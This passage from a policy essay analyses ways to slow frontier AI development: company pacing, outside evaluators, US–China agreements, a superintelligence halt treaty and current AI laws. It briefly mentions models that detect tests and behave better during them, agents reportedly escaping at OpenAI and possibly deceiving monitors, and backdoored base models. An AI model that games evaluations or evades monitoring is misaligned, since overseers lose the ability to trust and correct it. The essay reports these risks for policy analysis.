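These effects can shrink a delay, as a calculation with illustrative numbers (not taken from the forecasters' model) shows. Suppose that, after allowing for the research that continues, the postponement sets Anthropic back by ten days, and that Anthropic would have been the first to reach a dangerous capability in one case out of four. In the other three cases, the delay doesn't change when the world first faces the danger. The average postponement is then at most 2.5 days, and less if a rival gets there during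 the ten days. The same six-week delay would probably achieve much more if all the leading developers took it together and also paused the research that makes the next run more efficient.

The delay may have other benefits. Better security makes the model harder to steal. Anthropic might also influence its competitors by example. Amodei says he has told new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This method needs no agreement, so it carries little antitrust risk. It probably works better for inexpensive practices than for delays that could lose a company customers.

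In his second essay, Amodei moves from asking companies to coordinate to calling for a law. He proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic intends its actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. It could reverse them at any time, whereas a law would bind both Anthropic and its American competitors.

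### Are the outside evaluators in place?

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

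Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund their work. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may be less willing than a non-profit to upset a leading developer.

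The first results appeared on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the evaluators were willing to question the company's judgement in public.

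METR could not publish all the reasons for its conclusions. It explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence. This is a reasonable compromise for a safety report, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

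The finding about speed also matters for the subscribers' lawsuit, because a company that has doubled its pace does not look much like a member of a successful slowdown cartel. But the company might have gone even faster without the talks, and the comparison covers a whole year, most of it before Amodei's essay.

### What would make a truce between companies hold?

The two-country race model can serve as a rough guide to companies. When racing lowered each side's payoff by 25, a country did better by holding back only if it was at least 64% sure that its rival would too. Five developers signed the White House Accord, so each has four rivals among the signatories. If any one of them could break a truce, and they decided independently, a company would have to be about 89% sure that each would hold back (author's own calculation), so a group truce needs more trust than a truce between two.

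Companies can hide how capable their best models are. Suppose a company is 80% sure that each rival is holding back, and none of them releases a model for three months. A rival that was secretly racing might also have released nothing. If it certainly would have, the silence is no evidence of restraint, and the company should still be only 80% sure of each rival, which is too low to justify slowing down.

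Evaluators could change this. If a team inside each company would detect a secret race nine times out of ten and never raised a false alarm, a clean report would increase confidence that the company was keeping to the limit from 80% to about 98% (author's own calculation). The evaluators would have to reveal only whether a company is complying, not how it trains its models. But they would have to be free to report a breach, and Anthropic's right to redact would be a serious problem if it covered those reports.

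Openness can also make a race worse. A company that learns its rival has doubled its speed has a reason to abandon its own restraint. Openness helps a truce only if the companies are holding back, or if there is still time to persuade the one that isn't to slow down.

#### Splitting up the reason to race

In the same model, racing against a cautious rival is worth 16 to a company, counting the value of coming first and the effect of speed but not the harm the company expects to suffer itself. That harm may be quite small, because most victims of a disaster would be other people. If the total harm were 100 and a company bore a tenth of it, its share would be 10, and it would still gain by racing. If liability law made it bear a quarter, its share would be 25, and it would do better to hold back as long as it expected the others to hold back too (author's own calculation).

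The Accord aims for better internal controls, which should make a disaster less likely but do little to change the value of coming first or how much speed helps. They could even make a truce harder to keep. Suppose the controls cut each company's expected disaster losses from 25 to 10. If the companies are already racing, each gets 50 instead of 35. But if they had been holding back and getting 60 each, the smaller losses would tempt them to race, and each would end up with 50. As there is no general truce to lose, the controls are probably still worth having.

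This comparison assumes that a company's safeguards work equally well at any speed. If racing means skipping the tests that the Accord requires, a company that takes its promise seriously must slow down a little, which weakens the temptation. The effect depends on whether the assessors and board committees can insist on tests that take time.

### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among the five developers would leave out Amazon, Microsoft and any company that the developers' former employees might start. A US law could cover these companies, but it could not cover Mistral in France or Moonshot and DeepSeek in China unless they wanted to sell in the United States.

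A US waiver would not protect companies from competition law abroad either. European competition law applies to agreements that affect customers in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only soft protection it has since offered for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. European regulators have already punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 they fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition over cleaner diesel exhausts.

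The companies' lead limits how long they could slow down before outsiders overtook them. The table shows how long leads of three to nine months, roughly the range of the earlier estimates, would last if outsiders continued at their normal speed (author's own calculation).

| Lead at the start | Leaders slow by 10% | Leaders slow by 25% | Leaders slow by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
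| 6 months | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 90 months | 36 months | 18 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but adds less delay each month. Slowing by 25% for 12 months delays the leaders by three months, and so does slowing by 50% for six. However much they slow down, the leaders can delay the frontier by at most the length of their lead. With a lead of three to nine months, they could not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

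Outsiders might slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models and published methods. Chinese developers also have far less compute, so they might find it harder to advance the frontier than to follow it. The leaders could then gain more time than the table implies. But a slowdown among the leaders could also free up chips and researchers for companies that had made no promise to slow down, and investors who wanted faster progress could fund those companies instead.

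## Which limited agreements between rival states have been proposed?

A truce among American companies can delay frontier AI development only by about as long as their lead over outsiders, so a longer delay would need an agreement that includes China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Others propose much smaller deals. This table lists the main proposals, from least to most demanding.

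| Proposal | Main risk it reduces | What each side would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Mistaking an AI accident for an attack | Almost nothing |
| Shared safety research | Accidents that spread across borders | That it isn't giving away valuable secrets |
| Ban on the most dangerous uses | Biological weapons made with AI | Whether the other side's models refuse to help |
| Testing before release | Misuse of new models | That the tested model is the one in use |
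| Speed limit on self-improvement | Loss of control | What AI systems do inside companies |
| Joint laboratory | A race, or a war to avoid losing one | That no secret project is ahead |
| Halt to frontier development | Loss of control, and most other risks | Nearly all advanced chips, and many researchers |

### Talking and sharing research

Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but have not said which incidents they would report. They could adapt a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI version might give a government 24 hours to report that one of its companies had lost control of a system able to reach foreign networks. The agreement would need no inspectors. If Chinese engineers traced an intrusion to an American data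 centre and Washington had not reported it, Beijing would know that something had gone wrong with the arrangement.

Both sides might sign because a phone call requires very little of them, but one side may not pick up. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American diplomats also complain that China ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. This is a good reason for the two governments to develop the "habit of talking" that *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends, since officials who already know each other may be harder to cut off.

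Shared research would go a little further. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, suggests that the United States and China exchange their best methods of attacking a model to test whether it helps with biological or chemical weapons. He points out that the Cold War rivals worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques. In 1988, for example, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which had not come into force partly because of doubts about how to verify it.

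Sharing safety research can leak useful secrets, however. Some people in China fear that it is a ruse to take the country's technology, and American officials fear the same of China. Both fears are reasonable, because some safety research also makes models better products. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety work and helped make chatbots popular. Methods for testing models and verifying agreements are safer to share, because a rival would learn less from them about how to build a stronger model.

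### Banning the most dangerous uses

In his September essay, Amodei described three further levels of agreement, which ABC News listed in order of difficulty. He thought the most feasible one would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or letting users make them.

The United States and China both have an interest in preventing non-state actors from misusing AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned that a biological weapon made by a non-state actor using AI could be catastrophic for both countries. The misuse of open-source tools by such groups was reportedly on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Wire China.

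Both countries already belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years. A new promise by governments not to make such weapons with AI would add little. A duty to stop their companies' models from helping anyone else make them would be more useful and easier to check, because each government could ask the other's public models for help and see whether they refused.

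Open-weight models are the main obstacle to a ban. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a serious ban would have to restrict which models developers may publish or require them to leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data. Chinese developers publish far more of their best models than American developers do, so most of the burden would fall on them. Even a deal with narrow, equal terms might therefore look to Beijing like an attack on its industry.

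Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI agreements may have more potential in the nuclear domain than elsewhere. The two countries could extend their promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control by agreeing, for instance, not to let AI agents attack each other's nuclear command systems. Both would benefit, because a government that loses contact with its own missiles may assume it is under attack. But neither could easily verify that the other was keeping the promise, and spies would still have strong reasons to explore those systems.

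### Testing models before release

Amodei's next level is an agreement to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body. A test could measure, for example, how much a model helps untrained volunteers plan a dangerous experiment. Each government could run the test on its own companies' models with observers from the standards body present. The observers would record a hash of the model's weights and later check that the model in use had the same hash. Anyone could check an open-weight model this way, but checking a closed one would require access to the data centre.

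A shared test might appeal to companies as well as governments, because a developer that spends months on testing would know that its foreign rivals had to do the same, at least for models they released. But the two sides might not want to share the most useful tests, because a reader could learn from good questions about biological weapons which steps matter in making one. Some models can also detect a test and behave better during it.

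Testing agreements have two larger gaps. First, an agreement to test doesn't reduce the risk unless it also specifies what happens when a model fails. If a government can note the bad result and approve the release anyway, its rival will reasonably expect it to do so whenever the race is close. Second, a test before release comes too late if a model causes harm during development, as with OpenAI's escaped agents.

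### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei thinks a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement would be even harder to agree on. He has proposed that US law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). An agreement between states could use the same kind of rule.

The length of the wait matters a great deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days come to about 12 to 18 months (author's own calculation). The longer wait could provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could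 keep using the previous model while they waited.

#### Does slowing down cost little?

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could greatly improve safety. Whether this is true depends on which country is slowing down.

If the United States automated most AI research six months before China, and progress then sped up to ten times its normal rate, the United States would be five years of normal progress ahead by the time China did the same. If both countries had agreed to limit progress to twice the normal rate, the lead would be only one year (author's own calculation). The leader would therefore give up most of its potential advantage, although it would still be six months ahead by the calendar.

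An American official who wants a decisive lead over China would consider a smaller gap a significant sacrifice, but the smaller gap is also what makes the agreement useful. In the race model, it brings the rewards for coming first and second closer together, so both countries have less reason to race. China would also have less reason to attack American data centres to avoid falling hopelessly behind. This argument is much more convincing if a five-year lead wouldn't be worth much in practice. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that returns to computing power diminish, so that ten times the compute gives much less than ten times the performance. A lead would also be worth nothing if the country lost control of the systems that produced it.

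The United States would lose more of its lead if China cheated than if both countries complied. If the United States kept to twice the normal rate of AI progress and China secretly went ten times as fast as normal once it could, China would close the one-year gap in about six and a half weeks (author's own calculation). Inspectors would have to detect cheating within days or weeks, which would require seeing what AI systems were doing inside companies. METR has this kind of access at Anthropic, but at Anthropic's invitation, and an American company would be much less willing to admit evaluators sent by Beijing.

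China might accept a limit on the speed of frontier AI research if it isn't trying to lead in that research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy, in which China expects to take ten years to catch up on chips, accepts that its models will lag until then, and plans to gain most from applying AI. A limit on frontier research would still let Chinese factories adopt existing models.

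But Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls. Chinese officials would be agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI while the United States continued to restrict China's access to chips. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that might lock the country into second place.

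Critics disagree about whether the idea goes too far or not far enough. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. A treaty would have to specify, for example, whether an AI system that fixes bugs in a company's training code counts as improving its successor. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who wants to slow down rather than stop. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can tell where the edge is, but Amodei's case for slowing down assumes that researchers can learn this from the models they build along the way.

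### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

The United States and China could try to reach advanced AI together instead of slowing down. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject disarmament as a template because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, whereas one that gives up frontier AI loses the medicines and economic growth AI could bring. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could share its own, but its rival couldn't be sure the leader wasn't keeping a better one.

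One proposal is for the American and Chinese governments to jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world. The laboratory would merge leading developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have the highest pay and the most compute. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, because having the same model is little help to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

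Giving both countries the same AI at the same time would remove the fear of coming second. In the race model, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating. If both had the same AI, A would equal B and the gain would be zero, however close the race is.

The plan would also make some cheating easier to detect. Even a modest secret project can matter under a cap on training, but with a joint laboratory it would matter only if it got ahead of the best-funded developer in the world. That might take a data centre large enough for satellites to find. However, each government would have the laboratory's latest model, and could secretly improve its own copy with far less compute than starting from scratch would take.

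Goldstein and Salib treat the spread of ideas between American and Chinese researchers as an advantage, but a government that still expected to fight the other might disagree. It would also worry that the other side's researchers had hidden a tendency in the base model, such as writing insecure code for one country's armed forces. Nobody can yet rule this out by looking inside a model.

Splitting the compute would probably be harder than merging the staff. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. If the compute for running models is divided in the same proportion, an equal split would move about 44% of the American share to China (author's own calculation). Building new data centres in China could equalise compute without taking any from American users. Either way, the United States would have to abandon the export controls it now relies on.

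The laboratory would also concentrate a lot of power, because two governments would control the most capable AI in the world and everyone else would get access on their terms. Goldstein and Salib address a related worry, about losing control of AI, by arguing that a joint laboratory could be more careful because neither country would fear falling behind. But the laboratory would have to stay ahead of every private developer to keep both governments in the project, so it could go slowly only if the governments held those developers back too.

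### A halt to the development of superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, presents the draft treaty whose limits Rahman tested. They object to plans that would continue AI development, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, and an international body wouldn't know either. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit others.

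The treaty would sort training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |

Under one proposed agreement, people could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek's R1. Member states would have to find existing chips, track new ones, and keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in a monitored facility.

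#### Why restrict research as well?

If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run at the legal limit in four years would achieve as much as one 81 times larger does today (author's own calculation). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

The treaty would therefore forbid research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. It would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so interviews and whistleblowers could cover many of them. They admit that restricting research is normally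 a bad idea. The research ban would also be the easiest part of the treaty to break, since a new algorithm can start as a few pages of notes.

#### Countries that don't join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and ignored everyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them.

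A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. The phrase could cover anything from a cyberattack to an air strike. Such an attack might start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

#### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should motivate them. This may be too hopeful, given that governments lived with a serious risk of nuclear war for decades. More practically, they suggest that states could begin with transparency and confidence-building, and add stronger measures as support grew. Lifland, who considers this treaty one possible model for a deal, would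 start with an American pause to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed because China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Another objection is that governments could use chip monitoring and the tracking of researchers to oppress people. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. They also propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a few people could hold such power only if they could control the superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to achieve that.

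The treaty would also delay the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. This disagreement depends partly on how likely extinction is and how long a halt would last. As a rough calculation, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 820 million of the people alive today, and about 62 million people die each year. Even if AI would otherwise have prevented all of those deaths, a halt that removed the whole risk would save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than about 13 years. If the chance of extinction were 1%, that limit would fall to about 16 months (author's own calculation). The case for a halt is stronger if future generations are counted and weaker if the halt might not work.

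Some people will think the treaty too weak because it leaves existing chips in place. A country that openly broke it might build something dangerous before others could react. Destroying the chips and the chip factories could lengthen the time needed to do this to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could use current AI, and they rely on inspectors and a firm response to violations.

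### What might the two governments accept?

China's official proposals partly overlap with Amodei's but start from a different complaint. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control, for testing based on risk levels, and for cooperation against misuse by terrorists. It also asserts that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of technology. The objection to unilateral measures is plainly aimed at American export controls.

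In July 2025, China published an action plan that called for sharing information about threats and helping poorer countries build data centres and skills. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised that September, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, so Chinese officials are familiar with the idea. But the framework is guidance, and none of these texts proposes a cap on capabilities or a system of international inspection.

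A ban on helping terrorists and a shared approach to testing therefore fit China's stated position fairly well, but a speed limit combined with export controls doesn't. China also prefers to negotiate through the United Nations, where developing countries have a large majority. Werbach expects China's influence in international organisations to grow, but thinks the organisations may lose influence. A deal on frontier AI would probably have to be bilateral, at least at first.

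Both governments publicly rejected a slowdown before their September summit. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman that day called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance, and that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Even so, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials from the two countries had just held an AI dialogue.

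Outside observers mostly expected a limited agreement. In *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, Goddard (2026) quoted a former Trump official as saying, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI." Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was also cautious about a slowdown but said the two leaders shouldn't be counted out. So far, the incident channel and the later understanding on military AI support the middle view that limited cooperation is possible but a sweeping slowdown is unlikely.

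### When do small agreements grow?

Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each side's deterrent. American and Soviet nuclear agreements did grow from modest beginnings:

- In 1963 the two countries set up a hotline.
- In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, and used satellites to check.
- In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and let inspectors visit each other's sites.
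- In 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces.

The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries added thousands of warheads over the following years by putting several on each missile. An AI treaty that capped chips but ignored algorithms could fail in the same way, which is the best argument for the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose despite disliking them.

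Several things helped the nuclear agreements expand. By 1972 the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, so an agreement would not leave either country permanently inferior. Verification also improved, first with satellites and later with inspectors on the ground. In the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The United States and China are far from equal in compute, and so far neither has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

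The last of these treaties, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor, which Perry World House blames on Russia's war in Ukraine and US concern about whether its own arsenal was large enough, given China's nuclear build-up. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) expect China to reach 1,500 warheads by 2035 and argue that bilateral treaties no longer suit a world with three nuclear superpowers. Frontier AI is still mostly a contest between two countries, so a bilateral deal is more useful now than it will be if others catch up.

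The first treaty to require the destruction of missiles came 24 years after the US-Soviet hotline, and AI developers may not give governments that long. But the US and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and a ban on most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. A frightening AI accident might lead to agreements just as quickly, especially if governments had already worked out how to verify them.

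## What can states do without their rivals' consent?

A government can regulate its own companies and restrict what they sell abroad without a rival's consent. It can also threaten to sabotage a project it considers dangerous, work with friendly countries, and prepare its hospitals and computer networks for attacks. Some of these measures would help a later agreement, since any treaty on AI would need national laws and inspectors to carry it out, but others might convince the rival that no agreement is worth having.

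### What the law now requires

The European Union has the strongest rules in force. Since 2 August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers they pose, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

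The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also order a model off the EU market. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation (author's own calculation).

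| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Makers of models with systemic risk | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
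| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to remove a model | Yes, from the EU market | No | No |

SB 53, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. But each developer writes its own framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but still allows it to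 promise very little.

Its definition of an incident is also narrow, since a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's escaped agents apparently injured nobody, so the company would probably have had to report the escape only if the agents had also deceived it to get round its monitoring, in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million.

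New York's law largely copies California's, apart from the faster deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This power may matter more than the fines, because officials could respond to a new kind of accident without waiting for legislators.

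The EU's main weakness is staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The EU did not change its powers over general-purpose models. The reform that postponed the high-risk rules also made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

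### Will Congress replace the state laws?

The White House wants a light national standard that would override many state AI laws. In March 2026 it argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A patchwork of 50 state laws would be a real nuisance. But California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the state could not fall back on it if Congress replaced it with something weaker.

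Members of Congress have proposed several versions of this trade. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would set federal rules for frontier models and override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). LawAI, a think tank, called it the best attempt at a federal framework so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the pre-emption of state laws and strengthening federal powers. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports and place heavier duties on larger developers.

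A Senate draft reported on 14 September would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting Washington block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the Senate's bipartisan safety talks had stalled. The Republican Ted Cruz said he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not yet agreed on a bill (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

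Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). John Hickenlooper wrote to the candidates asking them to consider banning recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026)). The public seems receptive, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a strong law would need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

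The Trump administration has sometimes acted without a new law. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. But that month the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards (Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). LawAI cited the Fable case as evidence that the government needs a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate" way to deal with such risks. Companies can't plan for unexpected licence requirements, and the public can't easily tell whether safety or politics prompted them.

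### Should passing a test be compulsory?

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, proposed that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

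The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. A public agency could run the tests, or the government could license and inspect private evaluators. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report accidents in these four areas.

Until then Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure laws, because rules written before the dangers were clear might address the wrong ones. Based on the company's experience with its own safety policy, Amodei thinks a fixed list of requirements could easily take up 95% of the compliance work while mattering very little. That is a good reason for Congress to name the risks and leave the choice of tests to a body that can revise them.

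#### Who would benefit?

Compulsory testing, like the call for pacing, raises the suspicion that large companies want rules that small ones can't afford to follow. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, said in response to a later post by Amodei that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the industry was not united behind it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed two industry groups that opposed the bill and three more that opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

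Suppose the tests cost $20 million per model. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 4% for a developer with revenue of $500 million. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million for any developer that rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their top speed, so the tests would add 14% (author's own calculation). The extra cost could discourage a few ambitious newcomers, but a start-up building a smaller model would pay nothing.

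The exemption becomes riskier as methods improve. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with about 10²⁵ operations and fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover that developer, along with many small ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them.

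A government could also use a power to block models for political ends. Amodei wants to limit the power to the four risks and add protections against favouritism. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a good reason for such safeguards, since one federal court found that officials had used a security law to retaliate against the company.

### Would these rules lose the race?

Opponents of regulation often say it would hand the lead to China. How much a rule slows developers depends mainly on whether it delays the release of a finished model or work on the next one.

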